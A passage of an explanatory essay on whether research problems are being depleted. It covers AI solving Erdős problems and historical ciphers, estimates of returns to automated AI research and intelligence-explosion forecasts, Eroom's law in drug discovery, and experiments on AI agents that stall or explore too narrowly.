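The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. This excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, including them makes the cost per result nearly 11 times higher. Even then, a result would be cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

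The same model would probably solve a smaller share of the remaining 3,600 or so problems on a second pass, because it has already solved many of the problems it can solve. A stronger model could raise that share again.

### A list of ciphers nearly used up

People using AI solved historical ciphers even faster. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, some of them centuries old. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 16, 2026), Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

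One of the new codebreakers was Carter Church, an AI engineer who used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The work took six hours and could have taken weeks without digital tools. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Historians could already break such ciphers, but it took so much labor that it was rarely worth the trouble. Church thinks AI mainly adds persistence.

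This is close to the example of the laboratory with 30 problems just beyond its budget, except that the boom lasted weeks instead of years. When a tool is fast and anyone can use it, its easy problems run out quickly. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years, because there is too little relevant data to help AI solve them. The success rate from September and October would be far too high an estimate for those ciphers.

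Transcribing archives may stay productive for longer than solving ciphers, because it creates material for new research, while each solved cipher leaves one fewer to solve. Historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris, a job that would have taken several decades by hand. The system recognizes between 88% and 94% of characters correctly. Its transcriptions have already revealed details of the cathedral's building work and its care of abandoned children. Julie Claustre, who leads the project, told The Straits Times that automation makes new kinds of inquiry possible.

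### Are good problems becoming scarce?

Mathematicians disagree about which of these cases their own field resembles. Terence Tao (2026) argued that people are now using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He compares the situation to a country that is surrounded by ocean but running short of drinking water. Anyone can make up a new problem, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but most such problems lead to no further insight, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn much by trying them.

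Tao also argued that AI has evened out the difficulty of problems in many areas, so mathematicians can no longer use difficulty to find promising ones. Some problems are still too hard for AI, but no clear boundary separates them from the ones it can solve, partly because the technology keeps changing and partly because AI companies do not disclose their failed attempts or how they reached their solutions. Promising problems have therefore become the scarce resource, and even a rumor that someone is working on one can set off a rush to solve it with AI before the original project has matured. Tao worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions.

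The complaint about failures fits what OpenAI had released by then. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reports that finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. That figure covers only the solved problems, so it can't be used to work out a success rate. The October release, a month after Tao's posts, gave the approximate number of problems attempted. But knowing that about 3,600 attempts failed doesn't show where the model's limits are. That would take a record of which problems it failed to solve and how far it got on each. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

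The claim that good problems are becoming scarce is harder to judge, because solving one problem can open up others. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers. One of the October papers, which tightens the limits on how unevenly prime numbers can be spaced, already supports four other papers in the same release.

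Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects more of this. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in all 372 results if they came to understand them. But understanding takes time, and AI models may solve the follow-up problems before people have absorbed the first results.

Tao is clearly right that AI can use up a list of good problems faster than people usually replace them. It is uncertain whether promising problems are becoming scarcer overall, because nobody has counted them and the examples of solutions leading to new results are at most a few months old. Bloom had hoped that clearing away the obscure Erdős problems would leave a core of difficult ones that mark the limits of current knowledge. That could still happen, but only if AI improves slowly enough for mathematicians to see where those limits are.

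### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Outside mathematics, AI has so far made it much easier to produce and analyze ideas than to test them in a laboratory. In a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 44% of 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

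Checking AI outputs also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the scientists reported saving about seven hours a week. Among those who saved time, nearly nine in ten spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and almost half spent more than a quarter. Robots can do some laboratory work, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou, quoted by Hall, says they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

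A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a month gains nothing from having 200 hypotheses instead of 20 if it chooses among them at random. If it can recognize the best ones, each experiment will yield more on average. So where testing is slow, the benefit of AI depends heavily on how well researchers or a value model select hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. The study did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, so they may be worth less than one would expect from their number. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which could use up the easy discoveries sooner.

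### Forecasts made just before a jump

Payoffs can therefore rise suddenly as well as fall, and a value model trained when payoffs were low may underestimate a direction that has just become easy. In the laboratory example, a model trained before the new instrument arrived would predict two solved problems a year when the true number was 12. If its developers retrained it while payoffs were high, three years later it would overestimate the number.

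Real forecasts could have been off by more than this. At the success rate DeepMind reported in January 2026, about 23 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems would have yielded a result. The actual number was 372, or about 234 counting only full solutions. The problem sets differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

An error like this can also change how the model ranks directions, since a new tool rarely helps all of them equally. A model trained on records from before 2026 might rate a neglected mathematics problem below a routine laboratory experiment, although AI had since made the problem much easier to solve and barely changed the work the experiment requires. As in an aging field, the model couldn't detect the change from the text of the proposal.

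Information about a new tool could help identify the problems it has made easier. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) suggests several signs that a problem is newly within AI's reach. Experts have already identified the problem, the necessary data is digitized, and the work suits the strengths of current models, such as reasoning across languages or writing custom code. Breen considers it most important that a proposed solution can be clearly proved or disproved. The Erdős problems and most of the ciphers fit these signs well, and laboratory biology would correctly score lower. However, Breen drew the signs partly from AI's successes in mathematics, so nobody yet knows how many problems show them but remain beyond AI's ability to solve.

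Excessive pessimism about a research direction is harder to correct than excessive optimism. A laboratory that overrates a direction will run experiments and get disappointing results, but if it underrates the direction, it may never run the experiments that could change its mind.

A cheap remedy is to retry a few abandoned problems whenever a much better tool appears. Suppose a laboratory picks 20 at random. The chance of at least one success is about 11% if the success rate per attempt is still 0.6%, and about 86% if it has risen to 9.3%. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, the check would cost $2,000 to $20,000. It would cost far more in a field where each attempt needs a year of animal experiments, and a laboratory there might reasonably wait for someone else to go first.

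## Whether AI research is getting harder

AI research has used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers can make each of these improvements only once. AI models that take over the research could find improvements faster with each generation if the remaining ones are only slightly harder to find, but will find them more and more slowly if they are much harder.

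### Measuring the returns to AI research

Estimates start with a measure of output, usually *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

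Analysts can measure input by the number of researchers, the computing power they use for experiments, or a mixture of the two. They then look for the values of λ (duplication) and β (depletion) in the idea production equation that best fit the history. A sudden rise in effort helps them estimate λ, because it shows how much progress speeds up when more people work on the same problems. A period of steady effort helps them estimate β, because any slowdown must then come from the progress already made.

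Effort and efficiency have often both grown steadily, and in that case the data reveal only a ratio:

*r* = λ/β

Growing effort pushes the growth rate of efficiency up, and depletion pushes it down. If the growth rate stays constant, the two must cancel out:

λ × growth of effort = β × growth of efficiency

So when progress is steady, *r* is simply the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort.

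### When AI does the research

As long as people do the research, effort depends on how many of them companies hire. AI researchers are different, because an algorithm that runs twice as efficiently lets the same computers do twice as much research. Effort then grows in step with efficiency, and the idea production equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.7, *r* is 1.4 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.15, so after ten doublings progress is four times as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.35, *r* is 0.7 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.90. After ten doublings, progress is only about a third as fast.

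Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. How quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. If β is 1 and λ is 1.4, *r* is still 1.4, but each doubling now raises the growth rate by 32% instead of 15%. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases using data that determine only *r*.

This calculation assumes that AI can do every research task, that computing power for experiments never runs short, and that the number of computers is fixed. If that number grows, progress need not fade even when *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.7, for example, the growth rate of efficiency settles at about 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3) times the growth rate of computing power.

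### Chess and other early estimates

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found their best data in computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, measure how much each new version improves its play. They also publish how differences in playing strength convert to computing power, with a gain of about 99 rating points equivalent to a doubling of speed. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests the project's testing platform completed each day.

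The best fit for 2013 to 2024 was a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives an *r* of 0.83. If AI models ran a project like this on fixed computers, each doubling of efficiency would slow progress by about 6%. But the standard error of *r* is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) gives a very different *r*, about 2.4. This shortcut works only if progress is steady, and the fitted values imply that progress was slowing. Growing effort raised efficiency's growth rate by about 9% a year (0.39 × 23), while depletion lowered it by about 26% a year (0.48 × 55). Many later estimates rely on the same shortcut.

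Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for four fields with much less data:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

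Each estimate combines a single average growth rate with a count of the people who published in the field. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, is among the least reliable. Its doubling time comes from a finding that better algorithms had helped solvers at least as much as better hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives more weight to chess, although it considers an *r* above 1 very plausible for software.

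### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Tadepalli measured efficiency mainly by the computing power a model needs to answer questions, not to learn. This is the right measure for automated research because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed set of computers can run. Combining four estimates gave an efficiency growth rate of 92% a year, compounded continuously, or about a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by 86% a year on the same basis, so *r* is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Only one of the four estimates directly concerns the computing power needed to answer questions, and using it alone would raise *r* to about 1.4.

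Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Tadepalli also lists 2025 estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
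| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | not given |

Most of the central values are slightly above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1, so the evidence is too weak to show whether progress would speed up or slow down. It is stronger evidence that AI research differs from research in general, since *r* is only about 0.3 for the whole US economy. For computer chips, *r* is about 5 if λ is 1 and β is 0.2.

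### Why the estimates are so uncertain

AI companies that hire more researchers usually buy more chips too, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. If research input had instead grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate grows about 3.3-fold a year, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give an *r* of 0.77.

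Experiments are a large part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not produce a released model. If AI researchers need more experiments to make use of their ideas, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power will less than double the useful research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

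The same problem affects older estimates. In the US economy, research effort and technology rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues consider 67 years of data worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the measured number of researchers had no effect on progress. That seems unlikely, but the evidence against it has to come from elsewhere.

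The record for modern AI is also short. Staff numbers began to grow quickly only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies have disclosed little about the computing power used to train models since 2024. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3.5-fold to tenfold when they include every stage of development. If inputs triple each year, this range corresponds to an *r* between 1.1 and 2.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether automated research would accelerate, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove only 24%.

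Some gains also appear only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. With inputs tripling each year, those rates would give an *r* of 0.8 for the largest models and 0.4 for small ones. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore depend on having more computing power.

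Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency. If training compute stays at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. An estimate of *r* based on years when computing power was growing would not reflect this limit. Neither would a value model trained on experiments from those years, and it might favor methods that work only when computing power keeps growing.

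However, researchers may have found large-scale methods mainly because they had large computers to use them on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computing power stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, though nobody has data on how well that would work.

### Fast progress with falling productivity

AI progress doesn't look like that of a depleted field. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

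The rate at which prices fall varies widely between tests. Earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) include yearly falls of about 3-fold and 24-fold on two mathematics benchmarks. Better algorithms are only one reason for the decline. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware becomes about 1.5 times as cost-effective and algorithms for running models become about three times as efficient. Together these would cut costs four- to fivefold a year. Prices have fallen faster than that, which they attribute partly to competition and to better ways of serving many users at once.

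AI can progress rapidly even as research productivity falls, as chips did, because research effort has grown so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. The growth rate would then stay the same while effort triples, so research productivity would fall by two thirds each year, compared with only 6.8% a year in chips.

If λ is 1, these figures give a β of 1, compared with 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the whole economy. Research productivity falls faster in AI than in chips or the whole economy because AI companies are adding resources so quickly. Spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although some of that paid for serving customers.

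If research effort stopped growing and β were 1, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year, for a total rise of about 12-fold over the next ten years. If efficiency instead kept tripling every year, it would rise 59,000-fold. A forecaster who extended the recent trend without accounting for the change in effort would therefore overestimate efficiency by a factor of nearly 5,000.

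Older measures of output have also grown more slowly than inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. They attribute this to computing making up about a fifth of the cost of research and development. Under their model, doubling computing resources raises output by about 15%, so output doubles after five such doublings. However, an index they built from AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, so the apparent gap depends heavily on how output is measured.

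### Would depletion slow automated AI research?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that depletion probably would not prevent AI progress from accelerating rapidly. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back.

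They acknowledge that these are large assumptions. Progress could also run into shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that take months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that total research effort across all fields will grow far faster once AI does about as much of the cognitive work as people, even if AI progress has slowed considerably. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This argument does not require *r* to be above 1, because it counts growth in computing power as well as better software. Depletion therefore weakens it less, but it depends on companies continuing to build data centers.

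Tadepalli's position is between the two sides. In this model, acceleration requires *r* to be above 1 and AI to take over research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't hold up the rest. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, and *r* was too low in 44%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, but the simulations suggest that slow gains in efficiency are a more likely obstacle than slow automation.

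Epoch AI doubts that software progress could accelerate by itself. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, past values of *r* partly reflect hardware gains, which would be missing if computing power stayed fixed. Choosing better experiments could make up for some of this loss, and the best model in TasteVal already used computing time more efficiently than human experts.

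Cunningham and colleagues tried to use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to check whether the process had already become self-sustaining. With *r* at 1, that would require each additional point on the index to add at least 15% to a company's effective research effort. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, and its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to only 9% per point, and the fourfold figure behind it is probably too high.

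But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so their result is weak evidence about what newer models can do.

Progress in AI research could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 each. If AI makes the first almost free, the total falls from $100 to about $50, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. AI will probably make the fastest progress where results are easy to check, so the remaining costs may be the ones it is worst at reducing.

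The most direct evidence of depletion in automated research comes from a METR experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. An AI agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Returns to human work fell much more slowly, and interviews with contributors suggested that people could speed up training by 1% for about $2,500 of labor. This evidence comes from one task and a single run of the agent, and newer models may get further. But people could still find improvements, so there were useful ideas left that the agent could not find.

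## Telling harder problems apart from worse choices

The AI agent stalled on NanoGPT while useful ideas remained, so it either tried the wrong ideas or carried out good ones badly. Most records of falling payoffs are harder to interpret, because the best available options may have become worse or researchers may have chosen less well among them.

### Splitting a decline in two

Suppose a field has two research directions, A and B, and researchers always put 80% of their effort into A and 20% into B. At first, a unit of effort yields a payoff of 10 in A and 5 in B. Years later, depletion has cut A's payoff to 4, while a new instrument has raised B's to 6. The average payoff per unit of effort is

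early: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9

late: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4

The average has fallen by 4.6. The fall in the best available option, from 10 to 6, accounts for 4 of that. The other 0.6 comes from worse choices, which have widened the gap between the best option and the average from 1 to 1.6.

The researchers' choices were worse in the later period because they kept dividing their effort the same way, favoring A, after B had overtaken it. Worse choices explain only 13% of the decline, but better choices could recover more than that. Moving all the effort to B would raise the average from 4.4 to 6, if B kept yielding 6 with everyone working on it. That would undo about a third of the decline, because it would also remove the loss from imperfect choices that existed from the start. Moving all the effort might be unwise, though, since researchers have to put some effort into the weaker direction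 to notice when it improves.

History rarely permits this calculation, because nobody sees the payoffs of options that nobody chose. If all the effort had gone into A in both periods, the records would show a fall from 10 to 4 and nothing about B. The explanation would then depend entirely on a number missing from the records:

| B's unseen later payoff | Loss from a worse best option | Loss from worse choice |
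|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 |

A few results from an unpopular direction would help, but they could mislead. The people who try it may be newcomers who lack the expertise to do it well, or funders may have approved only its most promising projects. If the payoff is measured by economic growth, it can also fall for a third reason, which is that companies fail to turn good ideas into products.

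### Why drugs became so expensive to discover

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years. This was a roughly 100-fold drop overall. In a 2012 paper, Jack Scannell and colleagues called this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backward, after the law that describes the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

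The fall is surprising because the tools improved so much. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Testing a collection of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. Yet drug candidates are more likely to fail in clinical trials than in the 1970s, and failures account for most of the cost of a new drug.

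Depletion is a common explanation for the falling number of drugs per dollar, but Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, criticize the usual version as close to circular. People infer from the fall that the remaining drugs are harder to find, then use that difficulty to explain the fall. The explanation may also underestimate how hard the early discoveries were.

Another proposed cause is competition from old drugs. An effective, established treatment makes undiscovered drugs for the same disease less valuable but no harder to find. If approval standards for safety or effectiveness become stricter, however, fewer candidates are good enough, and the same laboratory tests will seem less reliable at predicting which ones will succeed.

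Scannell and Bosley's own explanation concerns the tests that companies use to choose candidates, such as experiments on isolated proteins or on mice. A test's *predictive validity* is the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their performance in patients. In the model, a company tests many candidates and develops only those with the highest scores. Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients. If scores and performance follow bell curves, as in the main version of the model, the share of chosen candidates that work is

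| Correlation | Company picks the best 1 in 1,000 | Company picks the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |

If a company tests ten times as many candidates per pick but the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, it does slightly worse, going from 23% to 21%. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 in correlation as small or impossible to measure.

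Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one accurate test. In a version where one candidate in ten would work, a company using a single test correlated at 0.9 with the outcome has to screen 14 candidates for each success. With three tests in a row, all correlated at 0.6 with the outcome and with each other, it has to screen 70. A second test can make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts results in patients.

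Scannell and Bosley suggest two reasons why predictive validity may have fallen. One is that a good test for a disease tends to lead to a good treatment, after which companies move on to diseases whose tests are poor. This depletes the supply of good tests for untreated diseases, though there could still be plenty of effective molecules. The other is that companies may have chosen fast tests over informative ones, because managers can easily count how many molecules a laboratory screens but can at best make an educated guess at predictive validity.

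Harder problems and worse choices would both lower the same correlation, so the model cannot separate their effects. The model also shows that a small fall in validity would cancel large gains in efficiency, but not that validity fell. Measuring validity directly would mean putting many drug candidates through several tests and then giving them all to patients, including those that had failed.

The history offers some support for the idea that good tests matter. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers discovered many drugs by observing patients' responses, although they tried few candidates and often designed their studies badly by modern standards. Practicing doctors still find new uses for existing drugs this way, although only about 1,000 molecules are approved. But this does not show that companies would do better to return to the old methods, because the diseases those methods suited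 best may already have good treatments.

Drug approvals rose from about 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute this to better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. If they are right, better tests replenished the field's opportunities, and a value model trained on data from the previous decades would have been too pessimistic about those diseases.

Companies also choose which proteins their drugs should target, and they favor those that earlier drugs have already targeted. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) simulated this practice and compared it with a search that follows the network of interactions between human proteins. The current practice reached 1,121 proteins, with as many as 175 drugs aimed at a single one. The network search reached 4,055, with at most ten drugs aimed at any one. Companies therefore seem to leave many options untried, but reaching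 more proteins does not necessarily produce more working drugs.

### How biomedical researchers choose experiments

The missing payoffs are easier to estimate if researchers eventually try most of the options. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues used this approach in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015) to study how biomedical researchers choose which molecules to investigate. They represented knowledge as a network, linking two molecules if an article had studied them together. Using millions of articles published over 30 years, they estimated how researchers tended to choose the next link to investigate.

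They then compared this behavior with other strategies, testing thousands on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). They measured efficiency by the number of experiments needed to find a given share of the links known today, as Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*.

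Over the years, real researchers concentrated more and more on important, well-studied molecules and their close neighbors. The efficient strategies instead became riskier as the field matured, connecting more distant molecules. Andrey Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works in a new field, where many experiments have a good chance of revealing a link, but that discoveries take much more effort once the field is established.

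*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, first released in 2013 by three of the same researchers, offers a closer match to the example of A and B. It found that the mix of strategies stayed stable while the opportunities changed dramatically. The study divided the network into clusters of related molecules. The largest cluster shrank from 27.5% of the network in 1983 to 12.8% in 2008, so possible links between clusters multiplied faster than possible links within them. Scientists were still about six times as likely to repeat a known link as to create a new one.

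That choice can make sense for each researcher even when it is bad for the field. Papers that created new links received more citations on average, but their results varied more, and a young researcher who has to publish often may not be able to risk a failure. If so, telling researchers about better opportunities would change little unless funders also rewarded risk-taking.

Yeast researchers showed a similar preference for the familiar. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* shuffled the discovery years of the known interactions between yeast proteins. At the halfway point, in 1995, researchers had covered 390 genes, while a random order would have covered about 655.

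This is good evidence that researchers chose narrowly, but weaker evidence that they chose badly. Yeast biologists may have studied the most important genes first, just as companies tend to find the largest oil fields first. Rzhetsky and colleagues measured how quickly a strategy finds links, so a link between two obscure molecules counts as much as one that leads to a cure. Their simulations also leave out links that nobody has found yet, so they can show that researchers could have made the known discoveries with fewer experiments, but not how much value researchers missed by not looking elsewhere.

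### Running the same problem twice

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point with different choices, which they can't do with sixty years of drug discovery. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, using agents that repeatedly propose a solution to a problem, receive a score and try to improve it. Progress flattened whether they used one agent, four separate agents or a team of four that could see each other's solutions.

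They then had the software delete all the agents' notes, conversations and earlier attempts, and keep only the best solution so far. New agents started from that solution with an empty memory.

The cleanest test used a programming contest problem. Tan and colleagues took runs that had already flattened and continued them in two ways, each with 30 more proposals per agent. The average improvements and costs were:

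| Setup | Memory kept | Memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% for $6.66 | 4.5% for $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% for $27.51 | 7.0% for $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% for $24.67 | 9.2% for $15.32 |

Exhaustion cannot explain the difference between the two columns, because both versions started from the same solution and had the same improvements to find. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since each figure averages only three runs and the team's results varied widely. But deleting the memory helped on average in every setup and cost less, because the model had less text to process at each step.

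The agents that kept their memory had become conservative. Over the first ten proposals after the split, their typical edit changed 6 lines of code, compared with 40 for the agents that started fresh. One explanation is that a long record of failed attempts makes an agent less likely to try anything ambitious.

Agents were also bad at judging when no improvements were left to find. In a task to speed up a small program, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, almost always after writing that they had reached a plateau. These turns used 66% of the money. One agent wrote that it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles. It later got the program down to 1,644, and a team whose memory was periodically deleted reached 1,077. In another session, the agent proposed nothing for 11 turns although it had worked out a promising new design. It first rejected the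 design because of a miscalculation, then corrected the error but still didn't test the design because it seemed too complex and risky.

The same experiments also show signs of real exhaustion. On the contest problem, the team's average score rose by about 104,000 points in the round after the first deletion, 50,000 after the second and 18,000 after the third. Each round began with fresh agents and the same instructions, so growing conservatism cannot easily explain the shrinking gains. Tan and colleagues attribute them to the solutions approaching their upper limit.

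However, fresh agents could also keep overlooking the same good ideas, because deleting an agent's memory of earlier attempts doesn't remove the habits it acquired in training. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found that agents in separate runs often proposed nearly identical methods under different names. On one problem, which was to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones, every method from more than 20 runs followed the same template.

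### When a better answer is known to exist

ResearchGym provides the payoff of an option the agent did not choose, which historical records usually lack. Its five tasks come from award-winning AI papers published in 2025. The agent receives the data, the scoring program and the older methods that each paper improved on, but not the paper's own method. If the agent stops improving before it reaches the published result, a better method existed that it did not find.

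Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, three times on each task. Each run was limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. The agent beat the best older method in only one of the 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the published result. Most of its gains came early, with little improvement after about nine hours. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help, because the agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

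Better methods existed, so exhaustion does not explain the flattening in most of these runs. But bad choices do not fully explain it either. In a further test, the agent received a short description of the published method's main idea. On the task where all the agents had used the same template, it scored 78.5 with this hint, below both its best run without the hint (80.4) and the best older method (86.8). On another task, the hint helped it reach 83% of the published result, up from 49% in its best unaided run. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held the agent back more than a lack of ideas did. The evidence is thin, but it shows that a good choice can yield a low payoff if the agent cannot carry it out.

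In other experiments, instructions to explore more widely produced large gains. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Early in a run, the agents often found something that worked, then spent the rest of the time adjusting it. For example, an agent might discover in the first hour that changing a single component helped, then use the remaining 11 to tune settings around it.

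Zhong and colleagues then told the agents to read the relevant literature, prioritize bold ideas and check every hour whether their experiments were still creative. Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% with the same computers and time limit, and it did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, went from 4.4% to 8.1%. The agents had clearly left good options untried. Some of the gain may have come from better execution, though, because the instructions also told them how to keep the computers in use and run experiments faster.

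### What a value model learns from a bad choice

Most training records do not show whether a project failed because its direction was exhausted, because researchers chose the wrong version of it, or because they did the work badly. A value model can therefore wrongly score the direction as bad in any of these cases.

In the example of A and B, suppose the later records name the field but not the direction. The value model will learn that projects in this field yield 4.4 on average. If another field yields 5, the model will recommend leaving this one, although B yields 6. Recording the direction solves the problem if researchers have tried B often and competently enough. If nobody has tried B, the model has to estimate its yield from similar projects, and the most similar ones may all belong to A.

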